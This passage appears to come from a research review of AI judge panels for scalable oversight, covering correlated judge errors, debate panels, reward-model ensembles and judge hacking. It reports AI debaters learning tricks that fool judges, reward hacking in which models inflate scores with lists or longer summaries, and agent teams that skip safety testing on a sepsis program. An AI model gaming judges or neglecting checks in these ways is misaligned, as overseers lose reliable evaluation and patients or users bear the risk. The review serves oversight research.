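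Another limitation is that Kohli could identify the best single judge only by checking all nine against the answers. Results on one kind of question are a poor guide to which judge will be best on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on RewardBench and SNLI, but on MNLI it was right 68.3% of the time, 3.7 points less than the panel. Among the 32 newer models, Grok 4.6 was the least accurate on MNLI but the most accurate on AlphaNLI.

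### What the panel is competing against

In 2024 the usual way to score an AI system's answers automatically was to ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using three smaller models from different companies instead: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers worked at Cohere. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and an AI system's answer, and decided whether the system's answer was correct. Verga and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

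| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average of the three members | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three question sets at between a seventh and an eighth of the cost. It also slightly beat its own best member on two sets and narrowly lost to it on the third, though Kohli describes the study as a comparison with the average judge. When Verga and colleagues had the judges rank chatbots, the panel's ranking was closer to human users' ranking than any single judge's was.

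Much of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's poor performance on this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with the reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, closing almost three-quarters of the gap to the panel. A developer could have gained most of the panel's advantage in accuracy, but not its lower cost, by rewriting the instructions for one judge.

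The panel also reduced judges' favouritism toward their own answers. On one set of harder questions, each judge that was also a contestant overrated its own answers more than any other judge overrated them. On a three-judge panel, such a judge has only one vote.

Whether a panel beats a single judge therefore depends on which judge the developer would otherwise have used. A developer who can't tell good judges from bad ones should compare the panel with the average judge, and one who has a reliable test of judge quality should compare it with the best. A comparison with one large judge mainly shows whether that judge is worth its price. The results from Li and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters and suggest another option.

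| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 66.0% | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| Best judge | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Majority of all 32 | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
| Majority of the five most accurate | 73.3% | 86.9% | 93.8% |

All 32 models voting together beat the average judge on all three question sets, but they beat the best judge only on SNLI. The five most accurate models voting together beat the best judge on all three sets by 0.3 to 1.6 points, a small gain for five times as many judgments. This comparison is fair because a developer can find the five best judges with the same test that finds the best one.

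The five most accurate judges don't necessarily make the most accurate panel of five. On SNLI, Li and colleagues replaced the second and fourth most accurate of 32 models with those ranked 21st and last, and the panel's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.4%. They attribute such gains to removing strong models that duplicate one another's mistakes. The new panel was the most accurate of 3,645 scored on the same 1,000 questions, so part of the gain is probably luck.

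Voting among a few of the best judges can also add almost nothing. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested sixteen small open models on whether other models' answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct. The judges could see the right answer, and a program checked their verdicts. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Laddha and colleagues then tried all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges. The most accurate panel was right 89.61% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Three independent judges of that quality would have reached about 97%. But all five judges came from two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, so the experiment is weak evidence about more varied panels.

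### Whether abler models err more alike

If the most capable models make the most similar mistakes, a developer who selects judges for accuracy also gets judges whose errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in more than 350 models. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Helm, run by Stanford University, supplied 71 models, and a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supplied 349. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%.

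Even judges who err independently will pick the same wrong answer more often than if they chose among the wrong answers at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also has limited relevance to a debate between two answers, because two judges who are both wrong must agree. In that setting, the relevant measure is how often both judges are wrong.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes a pair of models agree on wrong answers. On Helm, models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often, and models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7 and a shared architecture added 8.

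Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

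Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and *c*<sub>exp</sub> the expected agreement. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions with two possible answers if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. For two equally accurate judges choosing between two answers, κ equals the correlation between their errors. The version that Goel and colleagues used also accounts for the probability each model assigned to each answer.

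Researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models given further training to follow instructions.

The effective votes that Li and colleagues report for newer models imply average error correlations of 0.49 on MNLI, 0.43 on SNLI and 0.48 on AlphaNLI, all higher than among Kohli's older models. But their panel had as many as five models from one company, which probably raises the correlation. The newer models were also no more accurate on MNLI, averaging 66.0% compared with 67.5% for the older nine. The newer models may have converged on readings of the sentences that most people didn't choose.

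Faulty answer keys could also produce part of the trend. As models improve, questions with a wrong or debatable key make up a larger share of their apparent errors, and all the good models are marked wrong on the same ones.

Judges can share errors with the models they judge as well as with each other. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had been less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for those models' accuracy. A panel of judges from different companies can dilute a preference for one company's models, but it offers less protection when all the judges share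 a mistake with the debater.

### Predicting a panel's accuracy

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether error correlation can predict how well a panel will do. In most of their panels, one model answered the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers, and the majority decided. Their formula assumes that each question has its own probability *q* that a judge gets it right. Across questions, *q* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

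$$q\sim\mathrm{Beta}\bigl(ps,\;(1-p)s\bigr),\qquad s=\frac1\rho-1$$

In this formula *p* is a single judge's accuracy and ρ is the error correlation. Once *q* is fixed, the votes are independent, as in the earlier example with ordinary and misleading questions. If ρ is close to 0, *q* is close to *p* on every question and Condorcet's formula applies. If ρ is close to 1, the judges are nearly certain to all be right or all be wrong on almost every question, so more votes add little to the first.

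On two sets of comparisons between AI replies, predictions that assumed independence were typically off from the panels' real accuracy by 8 percentage points on one set and 9 on the other. The corrected predictions were typically off by less than 1 point and never by more than 2. The correlations were very high, between 0.94 and 0.97 for repeated answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models on one of the sets. The smallest of these models was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

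The formula also fits Kohli's nine models surprisingly well. With an average accuracy of 67.5% and a correlation of 0.39, it predicts that the majority will be right 71% of the time, and the actual figure was 72.0%. It predicts that all nine judges will be right on 288 questions and wrong on 47, while Kohli counted 290 and 51. Some of this closeness may be luck, because the formula assumes two possible answers and MNLI has three. With the same inputs, the formula limits the majority's accuracy to about 72%, however many judges are added.

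A developer could use this to estimate how much a panel would help before paying for it, by having a few judges answer test questions with known answers. The error correlation alone isn't enough for the estimate, because Panels A and B in the discussion of voting theory had the same correlation but very different accuracy. The estimate therefore also assumes a beta distribution, which seems about right for these judges.

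### Why the judges fail on the same questions

Kohli estimated that differences in question difficulty explain only 6.8% of the gap between the real and simulated panels on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question can be easy for people but hard for AI models. Since the beta formula fits so well, differences in how hard the questions are for these models may be enough to produce the whole pattern. This would be consistent with Dietrich and Spiekermann's argument that voters can be independent only once everything that affects them all is held fixed. It would not explain why the same questions are hard for models from seven companies.

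Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of these shared errors. AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, and some also train them on other models' output. The evidence is indirect, because few companies disclose what they use. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.44 within companies and 0.39 between them. We would expect a much larger difference if each company's own data and methods were the main cause. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

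In a more extreme case, Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two models.

The judges also receive the same instructions. Kohli reworded them, reversed the order of the possible answers and added some randomness to the judges' replies, and none of this changed the correlation much. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. But all nine judges received the same version each time, so this did not test whether giving them different instructions would make their errors less similar. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving one judge in each random panel of ten the answer options in a different order. This did not consistently make the panel's errors more varied.

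Instructions can also mislead every judge by leaving something out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied judges that rate work against a rubric, a list of criteria. It compared three ordinary AI judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. Because the two kinds work so differently, one might expect them to make different mistakes.

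In a study by Rao and Callison-Burch, ordinary AI judges mostly made the same errors as two decision models. The study took the twelve errors about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident from each of seven sets of ratings. Three ordinary judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases. The estimated rate for independent errors was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that same wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and the same correct rating. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. No panel that took the median of the judges' ratings was significantly more accurate than its best member. Escalation, which sent cases to an ordinary judge when a decision model was unsure, beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

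Human disagreement may again account for part of this. Among work rated by several people, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch list other possible causes, including overly literal reading, habits from shared training, reluctance to give top marks, and conventions that the human raters knew but the rubric did not state. Their data cannot separate these causes.

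In one set, made up of essays by learners of English, the human raters gave 36% of their marks in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three ordinary judges each gave at most 4%. A convention missing from the rubric could have caused this gap, but the Decider read the same text and, in one of its two modes, matched the human marks about as well as the raters matched each other. Nobody has explained why. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the same rubric to untrained people. If they were as harsh as the AI judges, the rubric would be the likely cause, and adding judges who read it would not help.

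## Experiments in which AI judges vote on debates or discuss them

Most of the AI panels that researchers have measured ruled on questions without hearing a debate. One example is the panel of nine judges that Kohli found to be worth about two independent votes. Carro and colleagues gave panels of three or seven AI judges the same debates that their human judges had read, and the panels voted on which of the two statements was true or discussed it.

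### Writing a belief into the prompt

Before reading a debate, the AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the true statement 85% of the time, and reading the debate lowered this to 79%. Carro and colleagues wanted about half the judges to start out wrong, as in the human experiment, so they added to each judge's instructions a true or false belief about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They also told judges to revise the belief if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

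The judges mostly kept the beliefs they were given. When given a true belief, Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time before the debate and 93% after. When given a false one, it was right 13% of the time before and 8% after. Neither change is statistically clear by itself, but in all seven sets of panels the debate again moved judges towards the belief in their instructions. By contrast, human judges who began with a false belief improved the most.

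Other models were easier to correct. With false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20% and GPT-4o from 18% to 27%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%.

### Votes by three and seven judges

Uniform panels contained only copies of Sonnet 4. For mixed panels, Carro and colleagues drew judges at random from five models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
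|---|---|---|---|
| One Sonnet 4 judge | 52.3% | 50.8% | – |
| Vote, uniform panel of three | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Vote, uniform panel of seven | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| Weighted vote, uniform panel of three | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Weighted vote, uniform panel of seven | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| Forced consensus, uniform panel of three | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Free discussion, uniform panel of three | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
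| Free discussion, uniform panel of seven | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Free discussion, mixed panel of three | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Free discussion, mixed panel of seven | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The free-discussion rows show the individual judges' average accuracy, while the vote and forced-consensus rows show the accuracy of the panel's joint decision. No panel's accuracy was significantly higher in the second column than in the first.

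Most of these figures are close to 50% because of how Carro and colleagues built the panels. Every panel started out split two to one or four to three, and each debate went to one panel whose majority held the true belief and one whose majority held the false belief. After the debate, three-judge panels voted correctly 95.5% of the time when the majority had started with the true belief and 12.1% of the time when it had started with the false one, which averages 53.8%. The experiment therefore mainly measured whether debates could overturn a majority planted by the researchers, and they rarely did.

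The design also limits what the experiment can show about panel size. Seven judges did not do significantly better than three with any method. But in both sizes, a false majority loses the vote if just one of its members changes sides and the other judges keep their votes. A panel of seven has four members who might change sides, while a panel of three has only two. So panels of seven with a false majority were right more often (20.7% of the time instead of 12.1%), and those with a true majority were right slightly less often (91.9% instead of 95.5%). Condorcet's theorem applies when each added judge is more likely to be right than wrong, but half the judges in this experiment were almost certain to be wrong.

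The weighted vote of seven judges stands out at 62.1%, but it was at 63.1% before the judges read anything. Its advantage came from panels with a false majority, which were right 42.9% of the time after the debate, twice as often as with a plain vote. Sonnet 4 reported slightly more confidence when its instructions agreed with the facts. Carro and colleagues rescaled the stated confidences before using them as weights. The rescaling must have widened the gaps, because three judges at 82 could not otherwise outvote four at 79.

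That advantage may not carry over to real mistakes. The false beliefs in this experiment contradicted what the model had learned in training, which may be why it held them with less confidence. A judge that is wrong because of its training would have no such conflict. Agreeing with the belief planted by the instructions also added 10 points to a judge's confidence after the debate, while being right added only 3.5. Judges with false beliefs were usually less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

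Changing the judge model made as much difference as adding judges. With the same kind of planted beliefs, a single Gemini 2.5 Pro judge was right 60.1% of the time after the debate, and a single GPT-4o judge was right 60.9% of the time. Both did better than a plain vote of seven copies of Sonnet 4.

### Forced consensus

In the discussions, judges shared their main points in the first round, answered one another in the second and gave their final verdicts in the third. When Carro and colleagues required the three judges to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, a statistically significant drop. The drop came from panels with a true majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Accuracy stayed at about 8% for panels with a false majority.

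Part of the drop may come from deadlock rather than bad persuasion. Of the 386 panels, 24 went from a correct majority to a result scored as wrong, and 5 went the other way. About 16 panels never reached agreement, and Carro and colleagues counted them all as wrong. If all 16 began with a correct majority, discussion persuaded only 8 panels to switch to a wrong answer, and the net loss from persuasion was 3 panels, less than one percentage point. A developer could avoid the losses from deadlock by using the judges' original vote when they fail to agree.

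The ten-point gap between voting (53.8%) and forced consensus (44.0%) also overstates the harm done by discussion, because about half of the gap existed before the discussion began. The consensus panels had the same make-up as the voting panels and had also just read the debate, but before discussing it, their majority was right only 49.0% of the time.

### Who gives way

Judges in the minority often adopted the majority's view. In uniform panels of three that did not have to agree, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

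This kind of conformity corrects a mistaken dissenter as readily as it misleads a correct one. In uniform panels of three, free discussion lowered the accuracy of judges with true beliefs from 97.1% to 84.7% and raised that of judges with false beliefs from 3.9% to 15.3%. Because the researchers had made true and false majorities equally common, the two effects nearly cancelled out and average accuracy barely moved. When a lone dissenter joins the other two judges, the panel's verdict stays the same, but a two-to-one split becomes unanimous, so the panel looks more certain than before.

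The average can still shift if correct dissenters give way more or less often than mistaken ones.

| Panel | Correct dissenters who gave way | Mistaken dissenters who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, seven judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Mixed, three judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Mixed, seven judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct dissenters gave way more often than mistaken ones, even though in panels of three the correct dissenters had reported more confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive. That would count against the assumption behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also say that judges with false beliefs may have held on to them more firmly. The difference in uniform panels of three is not statistically significant once they correct for the number of tests, and the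 contrast between uniform and mixed panels is clear only with seven judges.

### Why discussion helped the mixed panels

Discussion raised the average accuracy of judges in mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. In uniform panels of seven, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of panel is too large to be. The debate itself had lowered the mixed panels' accuracy by three points, so half of their six-point gain from discussion only made up for that loss.

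Carro and colleagues' mixed panels combined different models, but each judge also had to play a person with a given religion, race, gender, political affiliation and disability status. The uniform panels had no such personas. The result may be due to different models knowing different things and correcting one another, but the personas could also have contributed.

The personas may have mattered more than the mix of models. The five models, tested on their own with the same kind of planted beliefs, were right 52% of the time on average before the debate. Mixed panels of those same models started at about 60%. The choice of models can't explain this difference, so the personas probably weakened the planted beliefs. Judges with false beliefs also followed them least often in the mixed panels. Weaker false beliefs would have been easier for other judges to change, whichever models took part.

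Another result from the same study counts against the simple explanation. In the rooms where one person talked with two AI models, the models held opposite planted beliefs and had personas too. The debate raised the accuracy of the AI judges with true beliefs from 84% to 99%, and the discussion then lowered it to 88%. The accuracy of those with false beliefs rose from 22% to 33%, then fell to 24%. Using two different models did not make discussion useful there, but each model had instructions to argue for one of the statements, which may have made it behave more like a debater than a judge.

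In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the average judge in a mixed panel of seven was right more than half the time after the debate, whichever belief the majority held. They did not test voting with mixed panels, and a plain vote might have produced a similar gain with much less computation. A developer therefore can't tell from this experiment whether such a panel should discuss a case.

### What judges have to tell each other

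Laddha and colleagues also found that discussion made small AI judges less accurate, even though the researchers planted no beliefs in them. Three judges gave separate verdicts on whether another model's answer was correct, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

All seven panels in the main comparison did worse than their strongest member alone. Five consisted of three copies of one model, run with different amounts of randomness, and did 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points worse. The two panels of different models did 2.1 and 3.3 points worse. Both still beat the average of their members by about a point, so the result counts against using a panel mainly when a developer already knows which judge is best.

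The most accurate panel, three copies of Qwen3-4B, shows how the loss came about. When all three judges were right at first, the discussion ended and their verdict stood. When they disagreed, mistaken judges swayed the correct one in 35–40% of cases. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of right or wrong gives judges little to exchange, so a confident mistake can spread without anyone having to give evidence for it.

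Discussion may work better on tasks where judges have more specific evidence to point to. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of AI models looked for the faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. Majority voting, which counted a step as faulty only if more than half the judges had flagged it independently, caught just 38–63% of the errors. A moderated discussion did better overall. A majority vote misses an error that only one judge notices, but in a discussion that judge can point to the step and the others can check it again. A debate judge who spots a false quotation or a contradiction could likewise show it to the panel, but a judge who merely finds one side more convincing has no such evidence to show.

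Kaushal and Singh (2026) report a much more lopsided result in *DeliberationBench*. Five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions. In the simplest method, a single GPT-4o judge read all five drafts and picked the best. In the most elaborate, an AI advocate defended each draft through opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments before GPT-4o chose. The simplest method won 82.5% of the comparisons and the most elaborate won 13.8%, despite using two and a half times as much text.

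This is weak evidence against panels. GPT-4o also decided which method's answer was better, so the simple method won whenever GPT-4o repeated its earlier choice. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the comparisons instead, its verdicts matched GPT-4o's 68% of the time. In the other two methods, the weaker GPT-4o-mini ranked or scored the drafts without discussion, so their poor results are weak evidence about discussion. Even the elaborate version had several advocates and a single judge, so it didn't test whether several judges are better than one.

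### When each agent leaves the checking to others

Another risk in groups is that each member assumes someone else will deal with a problem, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) found signs of it in teams of AI agents, though those agents were doing a job together, not judging debates.

One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs low, but no program could do both. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.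 The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

The teams tested the finished program less often than the single agent did, noticed fewer dangerous failures and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Across all five models, the single agent's programs scored 24 points higher, and a statistical analysis attributed 84% of that lead to differences in these three behaviours. The analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The AI model that labelled them also had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

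Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not reliably help. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything, with and without instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give everyone the safety requirements in writing and to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it.

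Unlike these programmers, each judge on a panel has to rule on the whole question, so none can dismiss a flaw as belonging to someone else's part. In a discussion, though, a judge might still skip checking a quotation, assuming another judge has done it. Amplification is closer to the programmers' situation, because assistants answer separate sub-questions and a mistake in how the answers fit together may be nobody's responsibility. A single judge responsible for the final result fills much the same role as the safety lead, which is a reason to keep one even if panels settle the sub-questions.

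## Training an AI against one judge or against a panel

Almost all the judges in the experiments so far ruled on arguments from debaters that had not been trained to persuade them. Training teaches a debater to repeat whatever won a favourable verdict, and a trick that fools the judge is rewarded as much as a good argument. This is called judge hacking, and it can make a judge that was accurate at the start of training unreliable by the end.

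### How a small error rate becomes a large one

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the questions people ordinarily face from the questions that debates end on once the debaters are well trained. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. Trained debaters influence which question a debate ends on, and they may steer it towards the other 1%. People would then be wrong about most of the questions they receive in debates, but a test on ordinary questions would still show a 1% error rate.

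Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examine this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a jury of diverse judges might reduce the risk. The judges would need to have different weaknesses, because a panel gives no protection against a trick that works on all of them. The panels in Carro and colleagues' own experiments judged finished debates, so the results don't show how long a panel would withstand debaters that keep adapting to it.

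*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also proposes a remedy that needs no extra judges. One debater defends a claim, and the opponent may declare a small share of all possible questions unreliable and rewrite the judge's answers to them. The defender wins only if the argument survives any rewrites the opponent chooses. This protects against errors that nobody can locate, including errors that a whole panel would share. But it defeats true claims that depend on a few crucial answers, because the opponent would rewrite those. The developer must also know which set of questions to measure the small share against, since the ordinary set can differ enormously from the trained debaters' set.

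### Private errors and shared errors

A simple model shows what averaging several judges' scores can do. Let judge *j* give an answer the score

$$x_j = q + s + e_j$$

where *q* is the answer's true quality, *s* is an error that all the judges share and *e*<sub>j</sub> is a private error of judge *j*. Suppose the errors are independent of each other and of quality, and each has a variance of 1. One judge's total error then has a variance of 2. Averaging *n* judges shrinks the private part but leaves the shared part alone, so the variance is 1 + 1/*n*. For nine judges it is 1.11, and no panel gets below 1.

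Now let an AI write a hundred answers and keep the one with the highest average score, which is a crude substitute for training. If quality also has a variance of 1 and everything follows a normal distribution, the chosen answer has these expected values, in standard deviations above the average answer:

| Judges averaged | Error variance | True quality | Shared error | Average private error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
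| 1 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.19 |
| Very many | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |

Nine judges pick an answer that is 19% further above average in quality than a single judge's pick, but it also benefits 19% more from the error the judges share. As private errors stop raising the score, selection moves towards what still does, which is partly real quality and partly the judges' common weakness. A single judge whose errors had a variance of 1.11 would choose just as well as the nine.

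In this model, harder selection never makes the answers worse, because good answers and shared tricks are equally easy to find. In practice, quality often rises at first and then falls as training continues, perhaps because the AI runs out of easy improvements before it runs out of tricks. With nine judges, a trick that works on only one earns a ninth of the reward of a trick that works on all of them, so an AI that searches for tricks gains most from the shared ones.

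A developer might also subtract points when the judges disagree. The shared error raises every score equally, so disagreement depends only on the differences between the private errors. The penalty can therefore discourage tricks that fool some of the judges, but not tricks that fool all of them equally.

### What different verdict rules reward

Debate usually ends in a verdict rather than a score, and the rule for combining verdicts affects which arguments are worth learning for the AI. The table shows the expected reward for four kinds of argument before a panel of nine judges.

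| Argument persuades | One judge drawn at random, or the average of nine | Majority of nine | All nine must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two particular judges | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Five particular judges | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |
| Each judge with probability 60%, independently | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| All nine judges | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using the verdict of one judge drawn at random from a panel of nine gives the debater the same average reward as using its share of all nine votes. The random draw is noisier, since each debate earns either 0 or 1, but it needs only a ninth as many verdicts, and the noise averages out over many debates. The debater must not learn who will judge until it has finished its argument, or it can tailor the argument to that person.

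Under a majority verdict, a debater that can predict the judges has reason to write for the five who are easiest to persuade. It loses nothing if the other four see through the argument, even if they are the best judges on the panel. In the table, the argument aimed at five particular judges does better under a majority verdict, while the argument with broad appeal does better under the averaged score. A competent opponent makes the narrow strategy riskier, because the opponent needs to win back only one judge to overturn a five-to-four verdict.

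Averaging has a different weakness. A trick that works on only two judges still earns a reward of 0.22, which adds up over thousands of debates, whereas a majority verdict gives it no reward. But a majority verdict also gives no reward to an honest argument that persuades three judges, or to an improved version that persuades four, while an average rewards the improvement. A majority verdict is safer against tricks that fool only a few judges, and an average is safer when a bare majority of the panel shares a weakness.

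If the judges must be unanimous, a dishonest debater has to persuade even the most sceptical one, but a single stubborn judge can also deny an honest debater any reward.

### Experiments with groups of reward models

The closest evidence on training against a panel comes from experiments with reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers train an AI using these models' scores as rewards in place of human ratings. The experiments involve no debate, but the AI learns to score well with a group of reward models much as a debater would learn to persuade a panel of judges.

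Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five small reward models on the same data, starting each from a different random seed. They used a much larger reward model as the ground truth and as the source of the training labels. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the scores' variance.

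In one test, the AI wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the best combined score from a group of reward models. Using a group instead of a single reward model improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, true quality eventually fell when the five scores were averaged, but not when the lowest score was used or disagreement was penalized. Groups of four did noticeably better than groups of three, but a fifth member usually added little.

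In reinforcement learning, where the AI itself changes, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty twenty times larger to stop it, which made the final answers worse. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the AI trained on their average, but only by about 20% with the disagreement penalty. The AI had apparently been moving towards answers that some members overrated, and the disagreement penalty removed the incentive to do so.

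Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models for every task. This let them compare groups of separately pretrained reward models with groups whose members differed only in the last stage of training. The reward models in all these groups were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two separately pretrained ones scored the same sixteen answers, they gave their top scores to different answers more than half the time.

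Groups of reward models did better when their members were pretrained separately. When the largest reward models picked the best of many summaries, an evaluator preferred the chosen summary to the original model's summary 90% of the time for a group with separate pretraining, 87.3% for a group with shared pretraining, and 85.3% for a single reward model. The method of combining scores mattered less. Averaging was usually at or near the top, taking the lowest score did worse overall, and subtracting a measure of disagreement gave a slight gain with the smaller models on one task.

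Some reward hacks earned high scores from every reward model on the panel. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the AI's answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human data. When the AI was trained to summarize using human preferences, its summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When it was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became short and left out numbers, which made false statements less likely but also made the summaries less useful. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all generalize in the same wrong way to answers unlike any in their training data. A disagreement penalty gives little protection in these cases because the reward models agree.

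The two experiments' results may differ partly because of how they measured the truth. Coste and colleagues used another reward model as the truth, so any preference for length that it shared with the smaller reward models would have counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues had the same problem, because their main evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. A second evaluator, not trained on those data, detected more hacking.

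Later work has tried to make such groups more varied or reduce the computation they need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three separate output layers did about as well as three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes further variants, including averaging the parameters of several reward models into one and sending different prompts to different specialised parts. Sharing most of one model saves computation, although sending prompts to specialised parts generally increases the computation needed to run the reward model. But parts of one model have more in common than separately pretrained models do, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they would also share more hacks.

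The extreme case is an AI that judges itself. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training a model on its own verdicts made its answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. A panel of models closely related to the debater may come close to self-judging.

### Eight votes from the same judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were correct. The judge never saw the answer key and stayed fixed during training. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that attacked each solution before the judge ruled.

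The judge ruled eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of rulings in its favour. This resembles averaging the verdicts of a panel of eight identical judges. In the earlier model's terms, the only private errors are random differences between rulings, and the eight rulings share every other weakness.

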